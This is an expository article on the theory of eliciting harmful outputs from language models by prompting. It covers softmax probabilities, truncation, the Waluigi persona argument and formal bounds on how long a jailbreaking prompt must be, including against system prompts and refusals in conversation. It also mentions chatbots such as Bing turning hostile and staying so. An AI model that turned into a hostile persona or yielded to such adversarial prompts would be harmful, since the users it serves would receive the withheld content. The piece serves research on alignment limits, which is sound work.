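# Whether Any Harmful Output a Language Model Could Produce Can Be Brought Out by Some Prompt

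## What is the claim that any possible harmful output can be prompted?

The elicitation claim is that if a language model gives some behaviour a positive probability, however small, then some prompt makes that behaviour likely. A language model is a program that predicts text, and a prompt here is the part of the text it receives before writing that a user can choose. The claim matters for AI safety because developers train their models to withhold certain outputs, and this training usually makes those outputs very improbable but not impossible. Since 2023 its defenders have relied on an informal argument about characters latent in a model, and on a theorem that needs further assumptions, which many people omit when they repeat the claim.

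### Probabilities over text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a conditional distribution over next tokens: a rule that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that might follow. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities:

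P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so a long text has a tiny probability, even if it is polite. For example, a twenty-token thank-you note has a probability of about one in a million if each token has a 50% chance of coming next.

The conditional probabilities themselves nearly always come from the softmax function. The network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

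P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose that only three words could follow "Your letter was", with scores of 5 for "kind", 3 for "long" and −5 for "stupid". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.004%. It uses the exponential of each score, which is always greater than zero, so no finite score gives a word zero probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text that can be written in the model's vocabulary also has a probability above zero, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic and deliberate blocks on particular tokens. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) bases its theory on strictly positive distributions and notes that the great majority of neural models in use have the softmax design.

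A program still has to turn the probabilities into words. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so "stupid" would follow "Your letter was" about four times in 100,000. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it prints "kind" every time, even though the probability of "stupid" is above zero. A user would need a different prompt, one that makes "stupid" the most probable token, to get that word from greedy decoding.

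*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two stages in which developers build an AI assistant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents continue, including books, news articles, code and web forum conversations. Post-training then adjusts the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant so that the assistant's replies better match what the developers prefer. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that makes harmful outputs rarer. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's replies, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and an optimisation procedure then shifts the first model towards replies with high predicted ratings, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce what its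 developers trained it to withhold.

This procedure does not set any probability to zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes many common alignment methods as a reweighting of the model's possible outputs. Outputs that were possible before training often remain possible afterwards, at a lower probability.

### The claim in a weak and a strong form

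The elicitation claim has a weak and a strong version. In both, b is a behaviour, P(b) is its probability when the user adds nothing, and P(b | s) is its probability after the prompt s.

- **Weak form:** whenever P(b) > 0, some prompt s gives P(b | s) > P(b).
- **Strong form:** whenever P(b) > 0, then for every ε > 0, however small, some prompt s gives P(b | s) > 1 − ε.

A prompt that raises the chance of a rude reply from one in a million to two in a million satisfies the weak form of the claim. Few people who have seen a model's tone shift with its context would dispute that such prompts exist for most behaviours. The strong form requires a prompt after which 99% of replies are rude, another after which 99.99% are, and so on, arbitrarily close to 100%.

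In both versions of the claim, someone chooses a prompt and gets the harmful behaviour more or less on demand. This differs from harmful text that may appear by chance. If one reply in a million is rude, a service that sends ten million replies a day will send about ten rude ones through random sampling alone, even if nobody tries to elicit them.

The claim also depends on whether the behaviour is one exact string or a class of strings, such as all replies that a reasonable reader would find rude. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) treats these as separate search problems. For a class, the target is a written description of the behaviour, and a second model judges how well each response fits it. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its members, so it can be large even when every member is very rare. A prompt that makes 99% of replies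 rude may still give any particular insult a probability of one in a billion. A prompt that makes one rude sentence nearly certain, however, also makes the class nearly certain. The class is usually what matters for safety, since a user who can already write out the exact harmful text gains little from seeing a model print it.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the strong form a precise statement for classes. They suppose a function B that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some scale, politeness for example. The behaviour of a model after a prompt s is then the average score of the sentences it produces:

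B(s) = the expected value of B over sentences drawn from P(· | s)

A model is "γ-prompt-misalignable", for some γ between −1 and 0, if for every ε > 0 there is a prompt that brings this average below γ + ε. At γ = −1, nearly all of the model's output must be about as rude as the scale allows, which is the same as the strong form. At γ = −0.5 the condition is looser, and could be met by a model that was mildly rude every time or by one that gave the worst possible reply three times in four and a perfectly polite one otherwise.

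This definition leaves open which models satisfy it. Wolf and colleagues then prove a theorem for models whose output splits into well-behaved and ill-behaved parts that are sufficiently distinct, and their abstract qualifies the result with "within the limits of this framework". People who cite the theorem tend to omit this qualifier. *Emergence World* (2026), a paper on testing groups of AI agents over long periods, cites it as proof that prompts of bounded length can elicit any behaviour that has positive probability in the base model, and mentions no further condition.

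### Where the idea came from

The strong form rests on the idea that a model trained on many authors learns to write like each of them, and that the prompt determines which one it continues. Andreas tested this on a small scale. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author in equal numbers. Some believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article has a single author. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, each containing ten propositions, without labels showing who wrote them.

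The trained network produced articles that were each coherent, as if written by a single author. Of the articles, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% a B-author, and 36% only an author who believed everything. A linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state after five tokens with 98% accuracy.

Bayes' rule explains why so little text is enough. Suppose that A and B are equally large and share no propositions. An A-author draws every statement from A, while the author who believes everything draws from A only half the time. Five statements in a row from A are then 2⁵ = 32 times as probable if the A-author is writing, so someone who began with even odds between the two should favour the A-author by 32 to 1. The text so far is therefore evidence about who is writing, and it changes the prediction of the next statement.

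When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for A-articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. This supports the idea of distinct authors inside one model, though it is not prompting, since a user can type text but cannot set the internal state directly.

The pseudonymous writer janus had proposed a related view in the essay "Simulators" (2022), which distinguishes the model, a general rule for continuing text, from the characters in the text it writes. On this view, the helpful assistant is one of many characters the same rule could produce. Marks and colleagues credit both janus and Andreas for their own version, in which post-training selects and refines an "Assistant" from the characters the model learned in pretraining. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

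### The Waluigi argument

In March 2023 Cleo Nardo, in *The Waluigi Effect* (2023), turned the picture into an argument about safety. Nardo describes a model as a superposition of characters. The term comes from quantum mechanics, but the formula in the post is ordinary probability. Each character X has a weight P(X) before any prompt, and after a prompt its weight is proportional to

P(X) × (the probability that X would produce the prompt)

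A prompt gives more weight to the characters that would have been likely to write it. The model's probabilities for the next token are then an average of all the characters' probabilities, using these new weights.

Nardo's thesis is that training a model towards a desirable property makes the exact opposite easier to elicit. Nardo calls a character that has the property a "luigi" and one that only appears to have it a "waluigi", after Nintendo's Luigi and his rival Waluigi. The post gives several reasons why specifying one should make the other easier to elicit. In ordinary text, a rule often appears near examples of people breaking it, so a strict rule is a sign that somebody will break it. Stories also tend to pair a hero with an inverted rival. Nardo also argues from description length that most of a character's specification describes its traits, such as what politeness is and where it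 applies. Once those are specified, turning a polite character into a rude one takes little more than a change of sign.

According to Nardo, "rude people are sometimes rude and sometimes polite", whereas polite people are always polite. A polite reply therefore fits both characters, while a rude reply fits only the waluigi. From this Nardo conjectured that waluigis are attractor states, meaning that a conversation can shift into one at any moment but will rarely shift back, so a long enough conversation will end in one.

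In a reply to the post, a reader used a small calculation to show that the last step does not follow. Suppose the luigi is always polite, the waluigi is polite half the time, and each starts with a weight of one half. Every polite reply then favours the luigi by two to one. After ten polite replies the waluigi's weight is 1/1025 and still falling, and the chance that a rude reply ever comes is 50%, the waluigi's starting weight. Another reader partly defended the conjecture by pointing out that a model's context is limited. If it holds only the last ten replies, the waluigi's weight never drops below 1/1025. A rude reply then has a chance of about one in 2,050 at each turn, so it must eventually come, and if the waluigi stays rude after that, the luigi never returns. Nardo accepted the correction, wrote that the transitions "aren't inevitable", and added that a model can also get stuck in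 other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

The asymmetry matters more to the elicitation claim than the drift of a long conversation, because a user can supply the telling evidence instead of waiting for it. But the asymmetry depends on assumptions that the post does not prove, including that the luigi gives rude text a probability of zero or close to it. Readers objected that a good character may pretend to be bad, and Nardo agreed that some weight then stays with the luigi.

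A harder problem is that the probability of a single reply isn't enough to establish whether the characters exist at all. Suppose a model's first reply is rude 1% of the time. The model might contain an always-rude character with a weight of 1%, in which case a rude first reply guarantees a rude second one. It might contain a character with a weight of 2% that is rude half the time, in which case the chance of a second rude reply is 50%. Or it might be a single character that is rude at random 1% of the time, in which case the chance stays at 1%. Nardo concedes the related point that one can divide the same model into characters in more than one way, which threatens to make the theory "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial".

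The evidence that training for a property makes its opposite easier to elicit was also thin. It came largely from conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and stayed hostile. Readers replied that ChatGPT often returned to good behaviour after a single lapse, that its fine-tuning seemed to have made it harder to manipulate, and that Bing's trouble might come from poor fine-tuning. One proposed testing the claim by comparing a model before and after RLHF. A follow-up post, *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, argued that the effect should not arise for simple properties when the training data already contain both the property and its opposite.

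Lee and colleagues later proved a version of the effect within their own theory, where eliciting a benevolent character induces an antagonistic one. The proof does not show that Nardo's account is right, because the two theories combine characters differently. Lee and colleagues raise each character's distribution to a weighted power and multiply the results, while Nardo adds the distributions in weighted shares. In Lee and colleagues' theory, bringing out the antagonist and then suppressing it also reduces misalignment more, for small adjustments, than reinforcing the good character alone.

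Wolf and colleagues followed with a preprint in April 2023, in which they credit both Andreas and Nardo with the intuition. In *A Theoretical Framework for Analyzing (Mis)-Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), their short summary for general readers, they explain that a user can insert prompts that are "more typical" of the ill-behaved components than of the well-behaved ones, which raises the weight of the ill-behaved components. Unlike Nardo, who used stories and attractors, they stated their assumptions and gave a proof, which they published in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

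### Why the answer matters

Suppose that safety fine-tuning cuts the share of rude replies to ordinary requests from one in a hundred to one in a million. If the strong form holds, some prompt still makes almost every reply rude, and the training has at most made that prompt longer, stranger or harder to find. The average rate over everyday requests would not reveal this, because it can be tiny even when the worst-case rate is close to 100%. Wolf and colleagues conclude that any training that weakens a behaviour without removing it "is not safe against adversarial prompting attacks".

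If the strong form fails for even some behaviours, some outputs may be impossible to prompt even though their probability is very low rather than zero. Developers would then have reason to find out which outputs those are and whether training can make more outputs impossible to prompt.

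## Is a nonzero probability enough to guarantee such a prompt?

A nonzero probability is not enough. Almost every language model gives almost every text a nonzero probability, so we learn nothing about a particular model or behaviour from this fact alone. A model could be rude 1% of the time after every possible prompt, in which case no prompt would make rudeness more likely. For the strong form of the elicitation claim to hold, the probability of the behaviour must also depend on the prompt, strongly enough that some prompt can overcome a very low starting probability.

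### Why almost every text is possible

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the premise of the elicitation claim holds for gibberish as well as for insults. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues observe in *Taming AI Bots* (2023) that the possible sentences far outnumber the particles in the universe and are mostly gibberish.

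*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains why training encourages models to keep these probabilities above zero. The training penalty for each word is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. This penalty grows without limit as P approaches zero, so the model does better to give every word a little probability than to risk wrongly ruling one out. In the paper's idealised picture, each prediction blends the true distribution of human text with a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution over the whole vocabulary. If the smoothing makes up 20% of the blend and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, a word that no human would write at that point still gets a probability of about four in a million. A small positive probability may therefore come from avoiding the penalty, and not from the model having learned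 to imitate someone who would write that word.

Nearly everything is possible in this sense, so researchers who want to know what a model can do in practice use a stricter test. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) study how training changes the problems a model can solve. In *The Invisible Leash?*, they count a question as accessible only if the chance of a correct answer exceeds some threshold. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so answers much rarer than one in n will seldom appear. Soatto and colleagues likewise distinguish reaching a meaning with some small probability from reaching it almost surely. They argue that any well-trained model can do the first, but they derive the second only under further conditions.

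### Rounding and truncated sampling

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a tiny probability can be rounded to exactly zero. The smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format is 2⁻¹⁴⁹. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) calculates that softmax therefore rounds a token's probability to zero when its score is more than 149 ln 2, or about 103, below the top score. For bfloat16, a shorter format that is also common, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) give a threshold of about 92 in *When Attention Goes Blind*. They were studying a softmax inside the network, where rounding to zero makes parts of the network ignore distant words. But the thresholds come from the number format, so they also apply to a softmax over output tokens.

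Such gaps are large compared with the one in the earlier example, where "stupid" scored only 10 below "kind". Rounding to zero is more of a problem in coarser formats. *Microscaling Floating Point Formats for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2, converted to low precision after training, in which the probabilities of some words rounded to zero, making the average penalty infinite. Storing the probabilities in full precision solved the problem.

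A whole text can have a probability much smaller than these limits and still be generated, because the program draws one token at a time and never needs to store the product of their probabilities. For example, if each of 150 tokens has a 50% chance, the text has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, which is too small for the 32-bit format.

Decoding rules remove far more than rounding does. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes truncation sampling, which keeps part of the vocabulary at each step and sets the probability of every other token to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token. With p = 0.95, a program continuing "Your letter was" would keep "kind" and "long" and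 would never print "stupid". Top-p sampling can also discard ordinary words. Hewitt and colleagues point out that it can exclude "was" after "My name", because GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96%.

The premise can therefore be false for a program in use even when it is true for the model inside it. A suitable prompt may still exist, because truncation is applied anew for each prompt. Another prompt might raise "stupid" above the cutoff, or even make it the most probable word.

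### A model that ignores its prompt

A model could write one sentence at a time and make each sentence rude with probability 1%, whatever came before. Softmax allows this. If the vocabulary were one polite sentence and one rude sentence, fixed scores of 4.6 and 0 would give them probabilities of about 99% and 1%. Every finite sequence of these sentences would then have a nonzero probability. But no prompt, not even one of a thousand insults, would raise the chance that the next sentence is rude above 1%, so even the weak form of the elicitation claim is false for this model.

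Someone might try to rescue the claim by arguing that the model contains a rude author with a very low weight. Ten rude sentences in a row have a positive probability, after all. One can therefore write the model as a mixture, meaning a weighted sum of probability distributions:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved component that writes ten rude sentences and then continues as the original model would. P₊ is the rest of the model, and α is the prior, the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Since P₋ always begins with ten rude sentences, α cannot exceed the probability that the whole model does so, which is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Suppose α is half this maximum.

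If the prompt is nine rude sentences, the posterior weight of P₋ is its share of the probability that the whole model writes them. That probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and P₋ contributes 5 × 10⁻²¹ of it, so the weight is 0.005. The prompt has multiplied the weight of P₋ by 10¹⁸, but it is still only half a percent. A tenth rude sentence would raise it to 50%, but P₋'s run of rude sentences would then be over, and the eleventh sentence would have a 1% chance of being rude under either component.

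A longer run does not help, because a component that is rude for n sentences has a prior of at most 0.01ⁿ, and its posterior weight after n − 1 rude sentences is still at most 1%. The maximum prior falls towards zero as n grows, so the model gives zero probability to being rude forever, even though it gives every finite run of rude sentences a positive probability.

Suppose a model is a mixture of authors who write texts of unlimited length, and one of them is always rude. If that author has any fixed positive weight, long samples of its writing eventually make the whole model rude almost every time. This follows from a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on learning theory, sets out the theorem, which implies that the mixture's predictions converge to those of any author with positive weight, along almost every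 text that author would write.

The thesis also gives a simple case that shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that a component with a prior of one in a million always writes the same endless text. Whenever the model's most probable next token differs from the component's, the model has given the component's token a probability of at most one half. Each such error therefore at least halves the probability of the text so far. That probability can never fall below one in a million, because the component alone contributes that much, so the model can make at most 19 errors. This result does not apply to the prompt-ignoring model, because it has no such component. The theorem requires a positive weight for an author whose behaviour continues indefinitely, and giving every finite text a positive probability does not guarantee that.

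### How a prompt changes the weights

Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight for any two-component mixture. The mixture writes a prompt s with probability

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

The first term is the contribution of P₋. Dividing it by the total gives the posterior weight w(s):

w(s) = α P₋(s) / [α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)]

Dividing the top and bottom by α P₋(s) gives the form that Wolf and colleagues use:

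w(s) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) × P₊(s)/P₋(s))

The model's next sentence x then follows a blend of the two components, each of which has read the prompt:

P(x | s) = w(s) P₋(x | s) + (1 − w(s)) P₊(x | s)

Only two quantities determine the posterior weight. One is the prior α, which training has already fixed by the time a user writes a prompt. The other is the likelihood ratio, L(s) = P₋(s)/P₊(s), which is how many times more probable the prompt is under the ill-behaved component than under the well-behaved one. In terms of odds, the rule is just multiplication:

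w(s) / (1 − w(s)) = (α / (1 − α)) × L(s)

A prior of one in a million gives the following weights.

| Likelihood ratio of the prompt | Posterior weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 100,000,000 | 99% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 99.99% |

The posterior weight exceeds 1 − ε exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds ((1 − α)/α) × ((1 − ε)/ε). This threshold grows without limit as ε shrinks. Prompts can therefore push the weight arbitrarily close to 1 if and only if the likelihood ratio is unbounded, meaning that for any number, some prompt has a higher ratio. A lower prior α raises the ratio needed for a given weight, but if the ratio is unbounded, some prompt reaches any weight below 1 for every positive prior.

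Longer prompts can produce large ratios because the evidence from each sentence multiplies. If every rude sentence is ten times as probable under P₋ as under P₊, given the sentences before it, six sentences produce a ratio of a million. If each is only 1% more probable, the same ratio takes about 1,400 sentences. But the ratio can stay bounded even when every sentence favours P₋. If the first sentence multiplies the ratio by 1 + 1/1², the second by 1 + 1/2², the third by 1 + 1/3², and so on, the product never exceeds 3.68, however long the prompt. Wolf and colleagues exclude this case by assuming β-distinguishability, which sets a minimum for the average evidence that each further sentence adds.

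Real prompts also have to fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Wolf and colleagues mention in a footnote that one can restrict their set of prompts to account for this. A finite vocabulary and a finite window allow only a finite number of prompts, though a very large one. Softmax also gives polite replies a positive probability after each of them, so the highest chance of rudeness that any prompt can produce is below 100%. Taken literally, the strong form therefore fails for every such model, because no prompt can satisfy it once ε is small enough.

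That helps the developer little in practice, since the highest chance could still be 99.99%. The practical risk depends on how large the likelihood ratio can get within the window. P₋ outweighs P₊ only if the largest ratio exceeds (1 − α)/α, and it reaches a weight of 99% only if the largest ratio is at least 99 times that threshold.

### When the evidence has a ceiling

A model can respond to its prompts and still have a behaviour that no prompt makes likely. Suppose a model has learned from the correspondence of many offices. A user can write only the customer's letter, and the model writes the office's reply. One office in a million answers every letter rudely, and the rest always answer politely. Customers know little about the office they are writing to, so no letter is more than 1,000 times as probable in the rude office's correspondence as in a polite one's. The probability of a rude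 reply is therefore at most about one in 1,000, whatever letter the user writes.

The prior is then one in a million and the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1,000, so the posterior odds never exceed about one in a thousand. Even the best possible prompt raises the chance of a rude reply from 0.0001% to only about 0.1%. The weak form of the elicitation claim is therefore true for this model, but the strong form is false.

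The ceiling depends on what the user may write. Polite offices never send rude replies, so a genuine earlier rude reply would prove that the office is not polite, and the likelihood ratio would have no limit. The example works only if no letter provides evidence that strong, even by quoting such a reply. A developer would have to establish this for every letter that fits in the context window, which is much harder than measuring how often the model is rude to ordinary customers.

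### Why every model is some mixture

Anyone can split any distribution into components, so the formula for the posterior weight applies even if a model does not really contain two authors. Wolf and colleagues split the distribution by the sources of the training data. Each source contributes its own distribution over texts, and one can sort these into an ill-behaved group and a well-behaved group. One can also split the distribution without knowing anything about the training, for example by dividing all possible texts into those that begin with a rude sentence and those that do not.

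In the prompt-ignoring model, a prompt can select an ill-behaved component with certainty without making rude output more likely. The texts that begin with a rude sentence form a component with a prior of 1%. A prompt of one rude sentence is impossible under the other component, so it raises the first component's posterior weight from 1% to 100%. The next sentence is still rude only 1% of the time, because that component's bad behaviour was confined to the sentence the user supplied. In the earlier split, the component would have stayed rude for ten sentences, but its weight was too low to matter. Wolf and colleagues therefore require the ill-behaved component to remain ill-behaved, on average, after every prompt.

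The mixture must also apply to whole texts. In the prompt-ignoring model, each sentence comes from a rude writer with probability 1% and a polite writer with probability 99%. The writer is drawn again for every sentence, so a rude sentence carries no information about who will write the next one. Hewitt and colleagues' blend of human text and smoothing is similar, with new weights at every word. Neither blend has a fixed author that a prompt could help identify. A prompt can make one author more likely only if the same author goes on to write the reply, as in the encyclopedia that Andreas used to train his network.

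A poor choice of components can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose P₋ is an author who is always rude, with a prior weight of one in a million, and P₊ is a mixture of a polite author (99.9%) and an exact copy of the rude author (0.1%). Because of the copy, every prompt is at least a thousandth as probable under P₊ as under P₋, so no prompt can raise the weight of P₋ above about 0.1%. Yet one rude sentence in the prompt is enough to make the whole model rude, because the polite author would almost never have written it and nearly all the weight within P₊ shifts to the copy. Putting the rude author and the copy in the same component raises that component's prior to about 0.1% and removes the limit of 1,000 on the likelihood ratio.

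## Which extra assumptions turn the claim into a theorem?

Wolf and colleagues prove a version of the strong form for models that meet three conditions. A single component of the model must generate each text from beginning to end, one of the components must stay ill-behaved after every prompt, and each further sentence from that component must add, on average, at least a minimum amount of evidence about which component is generating the text. Some prompt can then bring the whole model's behaviour arbitrarily close to that of the ill-behaved component. The prompt can be short because its required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the ill-behaved component's prior. The proof depends mostly on the requirement that the component stay ill-behaved, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

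### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf and colleagues' framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, bounds the expected value of the behaviour score B, which runs from −1 to +1. It describes the mixture P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊ with three numbers, α, β and γ.

Suppose an office has two clerks, who never work on the same letter. The rude clerk writes one letter in a million and makes each sentence rude with probability 90%, whatever came before. The polite clerk writes all the other letters and makes each sentence rude with probability 1%. A rude sentence scores −1 and a polite one +1. A language model has learned to continue this office's letters perfectly, and a user can write the opening of a letter as a prompt.

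The prior α is the rude clerk's share of the letters, one in a million. The number γ, which is negative and at least −1, is a ceiling on the ill-behaved component's average score. Wolf and colleagues require that

B₋(s) ≤ γ for every prompt s

where B₋(s) is the average score of the next sentence when P₋ alone continues the prompt. The rude clerk's average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8 after any opening, so γ is −0.8.

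The number β concerns evidence. A rude sentence is 0.9/0.01 = 90 times as probable from the rude clerk as from the polite one, and the natural logarithm of 90 is 4.5. A polite sentence is 9.9 times as probable from the polite clerk, so it counts as −2.3. Over the rude clerk's own sentences the average is 0.9 × 4.5 − 0.1 × 2.3, or about 3.8. This average log likelihood ratio is the KL divergence between the two components:

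D(P₋ ‖ P₊ | s) = the expected value of log [P₋(x | s) / P₊(x | s)] over sentences x drawn from P₋(· | s)

P₋ is "β-distinguishable" from P₊ if this divergence exceeds β on average over prompts of n sentences drawn from P₋, for every n. The clerks meet this condition for any β below 3.8. The conference version by Wolf and colleagues starts at n = 0, while their preprint starts at n = 1, which leaves out the first sentence and adds at most one sentence to the prompt the proof requires.

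### The proof of Theorem 1

Theorem 1 states that a model meeting these conditions is γ-prompt-misalignable, and that a prompt can bring its average score below γ + ε with this number of sentences:

n = (1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof adapts a result about how models learn tasks from examples in their prompts. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assume that the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, and prove under mild assumptions that a model can learn one of these tasks efficiently from examples, with no change to its weights. Wolf and colleagues replace the task with bad behavior and use bad sentences as the examples.

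The argument begins with a prompt of n sentences drawn from P₋. The prompt's likelihood ratio L(s) is a product with one factor for each sentence, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each sentence. Each term averages more than β, so log L(s) averages more than nβ over all such prompts.

The values of log L(s) cannot all lie below their average, so at least one prompt of n sentences has log L(s) > nβ. That prompt is more than e^(nβ) times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. In the example of the two clerks, prompts of four sentences by the rude clerk have an average log ratio of 15.3, and a prompt of four rude sentences reaches 18.

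The posterior formula now gives the weight that is left for P₊ after this prompt:

1 − w(s) < (1/α) × e^(−nβ)

The model's average score is a blend of the two components' averages, with weights w(s) and 1 − w(s). No score lies outside the range from −1 to +1, so the blend can differ from B₋(s) by at most 2(1 − w(s)). Since B₋(s) is at most γ,

B(s) < γ + (2/α) × e^(−nβ)

With the length in the theorem, e^(−nβ) equals αε/4, so the last term is ε/2 and the average score is below γ + ε, which completes the proof. The smaller constant log 2 would be enough in place of log 4.

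For ε = 0.1 the formula gives these lengths, rounded up to whole sentences.

| Prior α | Distinguishability β | Guaranteed length |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 18 sentences |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 | 32 sentences |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 4 sentences |
| 10⁻¹² | 5 | 7 sentences |

If γ is −1 and every sentence is either fully rude or fully polite, a score below −0.9 means that more than 95% of the model's next sentences are rude. Making the ill-behaved component a million times rarer adds only 14 sentences to the prompt when β is 1, and about three when β is 5. The last row of the table shows that a rarer behaviour can need a shorter prompt than a more common one if its text is easier to tell apart from other text. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that training could make a behaviour rarer yet easier to bring out with a prompt, by lowering α while raising β.

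These lengths are upper bounds, so a shorter prompt may work. The formula guarantees that five sentences are enough for the clerks, but four rude ones also work. The bounds limit only the number of sentences, so each sentence may be arbitrarily long or strange.

The behaviour changes abruptly as the prompt gets longer. If α = 10⁻⁶, β = 1 and every sentence in the prompt supplies exactly the minimum of evidence, the ill-behaved component's weight is only 2% after 10 sentences, but 55% after 14 and 98.5% after 18. The weight reaches 50% at a length of (1/β) log(1/α), so a developer who tested only much shorter prompts would see almost no bad behaviour.

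### Most long prompts from the ill-behaved component work

Theorem 1 guarantees that at least one suitable prompt exists, but such prompts could be rare. Theorem 5, in an appendix, shows that they are common among texts sampled from the ill-behaved component P₋ if the log likelihood ratio does not vary too much. Wolf and colleagues require its variance over n sentences drawn from P₋, after any opening, to stay below nσ² for a constant σ.

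The average evidence then grows in proportion to n, while its typical deviation from the average grows only with the square root of n. A long enough text is therefore unlikely to fall far short. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can drop well below its mean, makes this precise. Except with probability δ, the log ratio is at least

βn − σ √(n/δ)

Once n exceeds 4σ²/(β²δ), the deduction is at most half of βn. The prompt then has at least half the average evidence, so doubling the length in Theorem 1 makes up the difference. A prompt drawn from P₋ thus works with probability at least 1 − δ if its length exceeds both

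(2/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) and 4σ²/(β²δ)

With α = 10⁻⁶, β = 1, σ = 0.35 and ε = 0.1, about 35 sentences are enough for 90% of the prompts to work, and 49 for 99%. The bound is conservative. For the rude clerk's letters, it gives 12 sentences at δ = 0.1, but a direct calculation shows that 97% of seven-sentence openings work.

"Most prompts" means most of the prompts the ill-behaved component would write. These may be a vanishingly small share of what ordinary users write, and the theorem does not establish how often a user would write one by accident.

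### A protective system prompt

Developers often put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. In the clerk example, the equivalent is ten polite sentences at the start of the letter. The polite clerk is 9.9 times as likely as the rude one to write each of them, so together they add 23 units of log evidence against the rude clerk. A user can cancel this by writing more rude sentences, each of which adds 4.5 units in the rude clerk's favor. Nine rude sentences are then enough, instead of four.

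Theorem 2 generalises this sum. It concerns a system prompt of m sentences drawn from P₊, and holds with probability 1 − δ over that draw. The guaranteed length becomes

(1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + (β′/β) m + (σ/β) √(m/δ) + 1

The theorem as printed has log 1/δ where its proof requires log 1/ε. The new number β′ caps the average evidence that each sentence of the system prompt supplies for the well-behaved component, so the user needs up to β′/β sentences to cancel each one. The square-root term covers system prompts that supply more evidence than average. The extra sentence at the end of the formula is an ill-behaved one that the user writes first, because the theorem's assumption that the components differ enough applies only after such a sentence.

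Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities with versions of the Llama 2 model and found β′/β = 1.5, σ/β = 0.35 and (1/β) log 1/α = 3. For a system prompt of ten sentences and δ = 0.1, the terms add up to 3 + 15 + 3.5 + 1 = 22.5 sentences, and the remaining logarithms add less than one more. The guaranteed length therefore rises from about 3 sentences to about 23. They also report values of up to 3 for β′/β and up to 1 for σ/β. With both at their maximum, the length would be about 44 sentences.

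These figures are more useful for illustrating the formula than for predicting what a user would need. The estimates of β′ and σ come from text written by an ill-behaved model, but Theorem 2 requires averages over text written by the well-behaved component, which can differ. The guarantee is also loose, since an aligning prompt in the experiment delayed the bad behaviour by only about one sentence.

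A system prompt would rule out P₋ altogether if P₋ gave the prompt a probability of zero, because no later evidence can raise a component's weight from zero. Theorem 2 excludes this case by assuming a finite β′. It also requires P₋ to stay ill-behaved after the system prompt, which is a much stronger assumption than staying ill-behaved in the middle of a rude letter.

### Conversations

In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the text it reads. If the user asks for something rude and the model politely declines, the refusal is evidence for the well-behaved component, and the next request starts from a worse position. Theorem 3 treats each good reply like a short system prompt that the user has to cancel. For k replies of length a₁, …, a_k, the user's total text must reach

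(1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + the sum over all replies of [(β′/β) aᵢ + (σ/β) √(k aᵢ/δ) + 1]

Suppose the model gives five replies of two sentences each. With the same estimates as before, the user needs about 41 sentences in total for the guarantee to hold, or roughly eight per turn. When the same ten sentences were in a single system prompt, the user needed only 23. The total is higher here because the theorem allows for an unlucky draw and an extra ill-behaved sentence at every turn.

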